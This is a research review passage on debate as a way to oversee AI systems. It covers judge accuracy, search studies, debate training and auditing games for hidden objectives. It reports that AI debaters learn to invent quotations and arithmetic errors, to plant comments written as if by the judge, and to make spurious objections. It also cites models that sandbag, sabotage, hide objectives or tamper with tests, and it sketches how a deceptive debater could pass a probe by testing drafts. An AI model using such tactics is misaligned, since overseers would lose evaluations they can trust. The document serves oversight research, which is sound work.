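Debate protected right answers most when judges were unsure of them. Among judges who began with a right answer and low confidence, 40.7% abandoned that answer after a consultancy, compared with 11.8% after a debate. Judges' confidence also became a better guide to whether they were right after debate, and a worse one after consultancy.

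Some of this effect may come from the choice of judges. All 68 took part in the consultancies, but Rahman and colleagues picked only 51 to judge debates later, choosing those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These 51 were hardly more accurate at the outset than the full group, but they may have been harder to talk out of a right answer. They had also practised on the consultancies.

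The experiments with AI judges avoid this problem because the same model can judge both debates and consultancies. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, was right 70.7% of the time after debates, 19 points more than after consultancies. Having an opponent therefore probably does help judges, although the human results may exaggerate how much.

### Who chose the sources

Rahman and colleagues collected the sources beforehand, so the debaters did not search the web themselves. The researchers started with the top 15 Google results for each claim and looked for sources supporting both the true and false versions. Sources for the true version were easy to find, but to find sources for the false one, they often had to search unreliable sites directly or look through lower-ranked results.

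The researchers therefore did the work of repurposing the tool for the deceiver. If the debaters had shared a search engine and had only a few searches each, the truthful one would probably have found good material at once, while the deceptive one might have run out of searches. The experiment may therefore understate how much an ordinary search engine helps the truthful debater on a topic that reliable sources cover well. On a topic that those sources ignore, a search engine could help the deceptive debater more.

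The judges could not read the sources either, so they had only the debaters' account of what the sources said. A judge who could open the links might have discounted an argument that relied on a site selling miracle cures.

The citations were also checked less strictly than the quotations in the reading debates. GPT-4o had expanded the short extracts from Google into longer texts for the debaters, and the researchers tried to make sure that the longer texts matched the originals. Some debaters had to paraphrase each key point and add a web address, and some AI judges were told to count evidence as verified if it had both. This shows that the debater named a source, but not that the source supports the claim.

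The truthful advisers may have had better material, despite the effort to supply both sides. They challenged claims with conflicting evidence in 52% to 56% of cases, as labelled by two AI models, and deceptive advisers did so in 43% to 48%. In debates, where there was an opponent to answer, the figure was 67%. But every debater and adviser had sources, so the experiment can't show how much the sources contributed.

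### An opponent without sources

The debates by Carro and colleagues help fill this gap because the debaters had no source text or quotation checker. The ten topics included supersonic aircraft and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic.

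Debate raised human judges' accuracy by about 16 points. With consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that chance could easily explain. An opponent can therefore help people even when neither side has evidence that the judge can check. The gain from debate was larger than in the COVID-19 debates, but this doesn't show that sources are harmful, because these judges had more mistakes to correct, different models did the debating, and each person judged only one debate.

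Carro and colleagues also asked some judges about a related claim that the debaters had not discussed. The judges' accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The debate may have settled a single dispute without changing how the judges understood the topic.

Adding an opponent helped AI judges less reliably. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

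Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, found a more serious problem with weak AI judges. They selected 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. In the debates, each model had to defend its original answer for five turns. They propose an alternative called disagreement resolution, in which the models look for the crux, the point that causes their disagreement. After each turn, either model may adopt the other's answer.

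The table shows the average accuracy across two pairs of models, two weak judges and three sets of questions.

| Method | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two advisers who never reply to each other | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Always accepting the better adviser's first answer | 64.6% |

Judges who read debates did no better than the 50% they would have scored by guessing, since one of the two answers was always right. They did better when they read two separate arguments, so the replies seem to have confused them more than they helped.

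Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations, but the judge contributed little to this result. The models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and one of the judges, GPT-4o-mini, then accepted their joint answer 605 times out of 607. The score therefore mainly measures how often two cooperative models settle on the right answer. It was slightly lower than the score for always trusting the better adviser, although a judge would need to know in advance which adviser was better. With stronger judges, debate scored about three points higher than disagreement resolution.

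Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are trying to find the truth, so their method is a poor defence against a deceiver. A deceptive model could refuse to change its answer and wait for the other to give in. GPT-4o might well have given in, since 36% of its recorded changes of answer in the experiment were from right to wrong. A shared tool could make the method safer if it settled the crux directly, but the models had no such tool.

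### Searching without an opponent

*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments with Americans that tested the common advice to look up a doubtful story online. Participants read recent popular news articles and judged whether they were true. Six professional fact-checkers rated the same articles, and their most common rating counted as the right answer.

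In studies 1 and 5, some participants searched before they judged an article and others did not. In studies 2, 3 and 4, each participant judged an article, searched, and judged it again. The table shows how many percentage points searching added to the share of people who called an article true.

| Study | True articles | False or misleading articles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. New articles | +7.2 | +5.7 | +1.5 |
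| 2. New articles, judged twice | +2.1 | +7.1 | −5.0 |
| 3. The same articles, months later | +4.7 | +6.6 | −1.9 |
| 4. COVID-19 articles | +3.0 | +6.7 | −3.7 |
| 5. New articles, with Google searches recorded | +15.0 | +10.7 | +4.3 |

Searching made people more likely to believe false articles in every study, but it usually made them more likely to believe true ones too. The last column roughly measures the change in truth advantage. It rises in two studies and falls in three, so search did not clearly improve people's ability to tell true articles from false ones. By a rough calculation, only the fall in study 2 is larger than chance would easily explain.

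The timing of the search may matter, because the results were less favourable to the truth in the three studies where people had given an opinion before searching. In study 2, 17.6% of those who had correctly called an article false changed their answer to true after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called one true changed to false. A judge who searches after hearing a debate would also already have an opinion, though the two situations are only loosely similar.

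The search results people saw are a likely explanation. In study 5, a browser plug-in recorded the first ten links that Google returned. People whose results included a substantial share of unreliable sites became more likely to believe false articles, while those who saw only very reliable sites did not. Aslett and colleagues did not assign people to reliable or unreliable results, so this comparison doesn't prove that the results changed people's minds.

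The wording of the search affected what people found. Of the searches that used a false article's headline or web address, 77% returned at least one unreliable link, compared with 21% of other searches. One article warned of an "engineered famine". Of the searches that used this phrase, 63% returned an unreliable site, while none of the searches for "famine" without "engineered" did. Reliable publishers had no reason to use the phrase, so searching for it led people to other sites that told the same story. Researchers use the term "data void" for a gap like this, where a search finds mainly unreliable support.

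Later work has mostly refined this finding. In *Query Smarter, Trust Better*, Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 765 searches about misleading articles from study 5. People who recognised an article as misleading had searched slightly more often (1.8 times on average, compared with 1.5 for the others), borrowed fewer words from the headline and found more reliable sites. The researchers conclude that how people search matters more than whether they do. This may be right, but people who search well may also be better at spotting false news for other reasons. The researchers' attempt to teach better search habits through the design of the search page had little effect.

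Two smaller studies found different effects of searching. *Online search is more likely to lead students to validate true news* (2023) reports that searching raised students' accuracy on true stories by 69%. It found no similar improvement on false ones, though the sample was too small to rule one out. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, searching lowered 104 people's average credibility rating for the content of misleading videos from 2.2 to 1.9. These ratings cover only misleading videos, so they can't show whether searching would also have made people doubt accurate ones.

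### Checking an AI system's answer online

A debate judge would check arguments from AI systems, which may be harder to check than news stories. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. The participants saw GPT-4's answer and knew it was usually but not always right. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI.

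GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. After their research, the participants were right about 74% of the time, so they would have done just as well by accepting every answer. The research increased their confidence in both GPT-4's right and wrong answers, but more in the right ones.

Many participants took a lack of contradiction as confirmation. One became more confident in a wrong answer after finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". That inference would be reasonable for someone who knew where a contradiction would appear, but most participants understood too little about surgery or the law to know where to look.

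Half of the participants also received a list of research questions written by GPT-4 to help them check its answer. The questions did not improve accuracy. When GPT-4 was wrong, experts thought only 39% of its questions were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer. These questions were meant to help, so a deceptive adviser who chose what the judge should look up could presumably do more harm.

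In a preliminary experiment without web research, 192 people talked to the older GPT-3.5 before answering. Those who also saw AI-written arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time, and the others 69%, a difference small enough to be chance. GPT-3.5 alone was right 75% of the time. Recchia and colleagues did not test longer debates. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026), which Recchia co-wrote, studies open-ended debate.

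### Competing search terms

These studies suggest that an opponent could make search more useful. People who search alone often borrow the words of the claim they are checking, and they don't know which missing fact would count against it. An informed opponent could suggest better search terms and point to that fact. For example, if Bob claims that the government has engineered a famine, Alice can tell the judge to search for this year's grain harvest. Participants in Recchia and colleagues' main experiment had no opponent to tell them which legal rule the AI system had overlooked.

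Bob could also suggest that the judge search for a phrase he knows appears almost entirely on sites that support his claim. The judge would get genuine results from their own search, which could be more convincing than anything Bob quoted. Alice would then have to explain why several sites agree with him, perhaps by showing that they all copied the same article.

An experiment to measure the combined effect of search and an opponent would need four groups of judges for the same claims: one with both, one with only search, one with only an opponent, and one with neither. In the COVID-19 study, no judge could search. In the studies of search, nobody argued with the judges while they searched. The experiment would also have to let the debaters find their own sources, because a deceiver who is given misinformation doesn't have to use any searches to find it.

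## Evidence from trained debaters and red-team exercises

Most of the debaters in the experiments so far were ordinary AI models that followed instructions to argue, without practice. But Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train systems, in which a model argues against a copy of itself many times and each win makes it more likely to argue that way again. With enough practice, a deceptive debater might learn what its judge overlooks, and an advantage for truthful debaters seen without such practice could disappear.

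The main danger is reward hacking, in which training raises a system's score without improving the work the score is supposed to measure. In debate, this happens when a debater learns to win by exploiting the judge's weaknesses.

### Practice with checked quotations

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first study to find that training debaters to win made a judge more accurate. A small Llama 3 model argued with copies of itself about short stories. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, could see the stories only through verified quotations that the debaters chose. Training raised the debater's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points. Training therefore helped the truthful side slightly more than the deceptive one.

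A lone consultant also got better at persuading the judge, who accepted its answer 36% of the time before training and 50% afterwards. But the judge became no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

By the end of training, the debaters were quoting 96% more words from the stories. The consultants seem to have quoted less, and almost all the quotes in their second speech were repeated from the first. Arnesen and colleagues showed the arguments to a different judge, GPT-4o. It largely agreed with the original judge about which versions of the debater were most convincing, but agreed much less about the consultants. The debaters had probably learned to present better evidence, and the consultants to appeal to one particular judge.

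Rebuttals contributed little to this result. The judge was right 68% of the time after hearing from one consultant, 75% after hearing from one for each side, and 77% after a debate. It was just as accurate when the debaters spoke only once and could not reply to each other. The opponent therefore seems to have helped mainly by supplying the other side's evidence. As in the earlier reading experiments, the effect of the quotation checker alone is unknown.

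### Better solutions and worse verdicts

In July 2026, Wells and colleagues trained two copies of a Qwen3 model on competition mathematics. One proposed a solution, the other criticised it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The proposer's solutions became more accurate, but *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* notes, in comparing the two projects, that the critic learned to win with spurious objections. The critic would condemn a whole solution in strong language without finding a real mistake. In longer debates, it sometimes agreed with the proposer at first and then denounced the solution in the final speech, when the proposer could no longer answer. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions.

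The proposer improved even though the judge got worse, because this kind of training compares a model's attempts at the same problem with one another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. It rejects most correct solutions, but they still earn more on average than wrong ones, so training still favours them.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind paper, reported a more encouraging result in August. One copy of a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, here called Alice, solved a hard mathematics problem. Another copy, Bob, criticised her solution in at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the experiment. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite then judged whether her final answer was right. It voted eight times, and each debater's reward was its share of the votes, so six votes for Alice gave her 0.75 and Bob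 0.25. Only Alice and Bob were trained.

Bob received a higher reward whenever the judge rejected Alice's answer, even if that answer was correct. He was therefore the deceptive debater when she was right, and otherwise the truthful one. The table shows Alice's highest accuracy on problems she had not trained on.

| Source of the reward | Alice's best accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI judge, no critic | 72.6% |
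| AI judge, after Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| The known correct answers | 77.3% |

Bob's critiques closed 45% of the gap between training on the judge's opinion and training on the correct answers, though the whole gap was under five points. More importantly, without Bob, Alice's accuracy later fell from its peak while the judge's approval kept rising. With Bob, her accuracy levelled off near its peak, and the judge stayed about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones. This would matter a great deal on tasks where nobody knows the right answers, because developers could not tell when to stop training.

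Without a critic, Alice learned to add comments to her solutions written as if by the judge or Bob. About 90% of her solutions had such comments by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written verdicts shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. Alice didn't learn to add these comments in the debates, though she still took mathematical shortcuts.

Bob was less successful. He pointed out steps that Alice had skipped, but he also quibbled about the wording of problems, such as whether a number should be real or complex. In some experiments he was instructed to confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because conceding earned him no reward.

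The word limits were essential, because in early experiments without them Bob's critiques grew longer until he won almost every debate. The team thinks that debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. The July results fit this view, so the two projects disagree less than they first appear to. DeepMind's problems were also harder for the model at the start, which left Alice more to learn from honest mathematics.

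In its plain-language account of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the team is not very worried about Bob's lies, because a finished system would use only Alice's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. Bob is like a lawyer who argues a case whether or not the client is guilty. This approach is reasonable as long as his lies don't teach Alice the wrong lesson, but it also means that a more accurate Alice isn't proof of a larger truth advantage, as the July experiment shows.

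### Lies that a simple tool could catch

The DeepMind team also tested a weaker judge, which had no hidden reasoning and had to answer in fewer than 50 words. Against this judge, Bob routinely invented quotations from Alice's solution or falsely said that she had misread the problem. These claims easily swayed the judge. When the team told Bob to mislead the judge, he also invented arithmetic errors.

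A quotation checker would have exposed the invented quotations, and a calculator would have exposed the invented errors. The team tested neither tool, but this is the best hint in the training experiments that simple shared tools could help a truthful debater. Such tools may also help when the judge can see all the evidence, since this judge could read Alice's whole solution and still believed false quotations from it.

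Giving Alice a turn to reply also helped. With the weakened judge, it raised her accuracy almost to the level she reached with the normal judge and no reply. The judge paid more attention to the mathematics, even though Alice had started writing in capitals and accusing Bob of dishonesty.

Another experiment separated knowing the truth from convincing the judge of it. The version of Bob rewarded for correctly classifying Alice's solutions learned to do so accurately, but the version rewarded for leading the judge to the correct verdict improved only slowly. Tools might help most with convincing the judge, because Bob can report a failed test in a few words and a judge with a code runner can repeat it.

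The team also told Alice to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and her accuracy eventually peaked at about the same level as before, apparently because solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a mistake. This result supports the truth advantage, but the test was mild, since a model that has learned a deceptive goal may be harder to change than one that has only been told to deceive.

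### Choosing the best of many arguments

Training runs are expensive, so the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated one with best-of-N selection, which means drawing N attempts from a model and keeping the one that scores highest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker model acted as the judge and scored each solution with each of its critiques. Selection pushes the arguments towards what the judge scores highly without changing Sonnet.

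A critic might help select the correct solution. Suppose the judge gives a wrong solution 0.9 and a correct one 0.8, so selection picks the wrong one. If the strongest critique lowers the wrong solution's score to 0.3 but the correct one's only to 0.7, selection picks the correct one.

The group tried this on 28 difficult problems in programming, visual puzzles and formal mathematics. On the programming problems, selecting for the judge's approval without a critic made the solutions less accurate. Adding a critic largely prevented this. A rebuttal from the proposer helped further with programming and puzzles but hurt in mathematics.

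However, selecting the most persuasive critiques made almost no difference compared with using an ordinary critique. This seems to conflict with DeepMind's early experiments, in which a critic that didn't train alongside Alice was no better than no critic. The most likely explanation is that picking the best of ten or twenty attempts involves much less optimisation than a long training run. With enough practice, a proposer could learn to get past a critic that never changes. Arcadia Alignment also suspects that the problems it used may have been too easy to show the benefit of a better critic.

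To save money, the group turned off the debaters' private reasoning. Critics often announced a flaw, realised it wasn't one, and tried another. By the time they found a real flaw, the judge had stopped trusting them. A critic that could run the program before speaking might avoid these false starts, so a code runner could help a truthful debater even if the judge never used it.

### Ninety-four per cent approval and twenty per cent accuracy

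*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested a model without an opponent. The small Qwen3 model answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers, and was trained to produce more of the kind it had accepted. The share of its answers that it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, but its accuracy stayed at about 20%.

Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer without its usual reasoning. This left room for a large gap between approval and accuracy, because the gap can't exceed the share of wrong answers. A model that gets 80% of problems wrong can gain up to 80 points of undeserved approval. When Zhou let the models reason normally, they got 76% to 88% of problems right, and the gap was only about 9 to 13 points. The headline figure therefore comes from a model working on problems it mostly can't solve, which is when people would most want a reliable judge.

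A panel of three models from different companies still accepted 55% of the wrong answers, even though all three had to agree to accept one. Telling the original judge to recompute the answer also helped little, and it accepted 72% of wrong answers. But when it had to write down its own answer before comparing, that figure fell to about 1%. The judge could have solved most of the problems, but seeing the model's answer had misled it.

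A judge with a shared tool might make the same mistake. If it reads Bob's argument first, it may set up the calculation the way Bob did and get Bob's answer. Having the judge use the tool before reading the debate would be safer, at least for questions with a definite answer. In Zhou's programming experiments, committing to an answer first helped the larger judges but made the smallest one slightly worse, because most of its own programs were wrong. A tool could also help judges that can't produce a good answer on their own.

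Zhou's experiment isn't directly comparable to the debate results, because it used different models and easier problems. The runs without Bob in the DeepMind experiment are a better comparison, and the damage there was real but much less extreme.

### Training debaters with tools

No debater or judge in these 2026 experiments had a calculator, a search engine or a code runner, so the experiments can't show how a shared tool affects trained debaters. They do show that much of what debaters learn is bluffing when the judge can't easily check their claims.

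If debaters trained with a shared tool, bluffs that the tool could expose would stop winning, and training would favour whatever tactics still worked. The truthful debater might learn to use short, decisive checks, while the deceptive one might learn to cite true but misleading results or argue about something the tool can't measure. Any early benefit from the tool could therefore shrink as training continued. Arnesen and colleagues' debaters learned to quote more and the judge still became more accurate, which is mildly encouraging, but their training was short and their models were small.

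Debaters might also learn to interfere with the tool. DeepMind's account of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* gives the example of a coding system that discovers it can change the tests meant to check its work. A shared code runner would have to be outside both debaters' control, or training could reward whichever debater tampered with it first.

The obvious experiment would be to train the same debaters with and without a code runner, and compare the judge's verdicts with the truth at regular points during training. It should include problems that the code runner can settle and problems that it can't, since a deceptive debater might learn to move the argument from the first kind to the second.

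### Debaters that inspect each other

A tool that reads the debaters' internals could in principle make some of these tricks harder. Hubinger's proposal in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* lets a debater win by exposing deception in the other's internals. It also allows cross-examination, so Alice can inspect a saved copy of Bob from two turns earlier and look for signs that he was already planning to mislead the judge.

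It's hard to say what should count as evidence against Bob. In Hubinger's version, Alice chooses her answer first and Bob has to defend the next most likely one, so the rules will often require him to argue for something he doesn't believe. A tool that detected insincerity would catch him each time, without revealing whether he was dangerous. Hubinger suggests that the rule could instead require debaters to care only about winning the current debate, but thinks this might be difficult to enforce.

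The debaters would also have to learn from the same reward how to read another model's internals, that doing so can win a debate, and what kind of wrongdoing to look for. A debater that happened to learn only one of these would gain nothing.

When an experimenter assigns the sides, the same tool could let the judge pick the right debater without understanding the question, because the insincere debater would usually be the one defending the false answer. But a debater that sincerely believed a false answer would pass the inspection, and a judge that had learned to rely on sincerity could be misled.

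### Finding a hidden objective

The closest evidence on whether inspection works comes from auditing games, in which a red team trains a model with a hidden flaw and investigators who know nothing about the flaw try to identify it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* describes a game that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran at Anthropic in 2025. Their model tried to do whatever it predicted automated raters would score highly, even when users wouldn't want it. For example, it had learned that raters gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong.

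Four teams investigated. Three had the model's weights and training data, and two of those three could also use sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into patterns that people can try to interpret.

| Team | Access | Found the objective? | Hours elapsed | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, data, sparse autoencoders | Yes | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, data, sparse autoencoders | Yes | 11 | 31 |
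| 3 | Weights, data | Yes | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | No | 14+ | 70+ |

The teams' times are only weak evidence that better tools led to faster success. The organisers created Team 1 during the game, by splitting a team in two after one researcher solved the problem in 90 minutes, before most teammates had woken up. Team 1's time is therefore that of whoever happened to finish first. Team 3, which didn't have the autoencoders, was also faster than Team 2, which did.

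Access to the training data made a clearer difference. About one document in 10,000 discussed the raters' supposed preferences, and all three successful teams solved the game by finding these documents. The autoencoders helped mostly by leading teams to them. Marks and colleagues later found that an ordinary search by meaning could have led the fastest team to the same documents, though the autoencoders worked for some queries on which that search failed. Team 4 had no access to the training data and identified fewer than 15% of the model's odd habits. Four teams of different sizes and backgrounds are too few to separate the effect of access from the effect of skill.

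### When more tools find less

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) could compare tools more carefully because their investigator was an AI agent that they could run repeatedly. They built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring one country's interests. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any was right.

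| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Three unusual ways of prompting the model | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| The same three, with a helper model that wrote and ran many prompts | 51.6% to 58.0% |
| Reports from an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| A tool that adjusts the model's internals to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The helper made a large difference because the agent rarely used the prompting methods well without it. When the agent had text completion, one of these methods, it never tried it in two thirds of its investigations. Tools that read or changed the models' internals raised success from 40% to 47% on one group of easier models. On the hardest group, the agent did worse with nine of the twelve added tools than with chat alone.

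Tools could also distract the agent. After reading the automated auditor's reports, it questioned the model about a third as often. It became much better at noticing one behaviour, deference to users who were wrong, but worse at noticing another that it had almost always found before. The honesty tool was worse still, because it often made models confess to faults they didn't have. A deceptive debater could use a tool like this to extract a false confession from a truthful opponent.

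Even accurate evidence didn't always help. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing in the answers to the tests. An autoencoder picked out patterns related to programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and never checked for cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. The debate judges who drew the wrong conclusion from an oracle's correct answer had a similar problem.

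Reading a model's internals has worked better in some other games. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), investigators looked for models that deliberately did badly on tests. Probes, which check a model's internal activity for signs of deception, correctly flagged one such model and did better than reading its conversations. But they also raised false alarms, and the investigators didn't know which results to trust.

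A limited budget makes the choice of tool more important. In the game described in *How to train your model organism* (2026), each use of an inspection tool used up two of the agent's turns. With or without these tools, the agent did much better the more openly a model mentioned its bias in its written reasoning.

People can sometimes find what automated tools miss. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, gave a researcher two hours to examine five models, three of which sabotaged their work without trying to hide it. An automated auditor had produced about 2,100 conversations. The researcher identified all five models correctly, but the auditor's summaries and average scores exposed only one saboteur. The auditor had detected the sabotage in individual conversations but lost the evidence when it combined them. A debate judge with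 a hundred tool results could miss the decisive one in the same way, unless a debater pointed to it.

All these games used planted flaws, which may be easier to find than flaws that develop on their own. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that it's unclear whether tools that help with planted flaws would also help with natural ones.

### If the suspect also has the tool

In all these games, only the investigators had the tools. The model under investigation couldn't inspect anyone, see the results or dispute them, so the games provide little direct evidence about tools that both debaters share. Shared access could help or harm the truthful debater, depending on what the judge sees.

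Suppose, with invented numbers, that a probe flags 80% of deceptive debaters and 20% of truthful ones, and that exactly one of two debaters, Alice and Bob, is deceptive. If Bob tells the judge only that the probe flagged Alice, the judge should put the chance that she is the deceiver at 80%. If the judge sees both results and the probe flagged only Alice, the chance rises to 94%. If it flagged both debaters, the chance falls to 50%, and Bob's report was misleading. Showing everyone all the results therefore protects a truthful debater from a selective accusation. These figures assume that the probe's errors are independent, which may not be true when the debaters are copies of the same model.

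A deceptive debater could also use the probe on itself before speaking. If each draft of a false argument has a 20% chance of passing unnoticed, a debater that can test ten drafts has an 89% chance of finding one that passes. A truthful debater gains much less from rehearsing, since its first draft already has an 80% chance of passing. Strictly limiting private use of the probe would reduce the deceiver's advantage, as would keeping the probe secret until both debaters had committed to their arguments.
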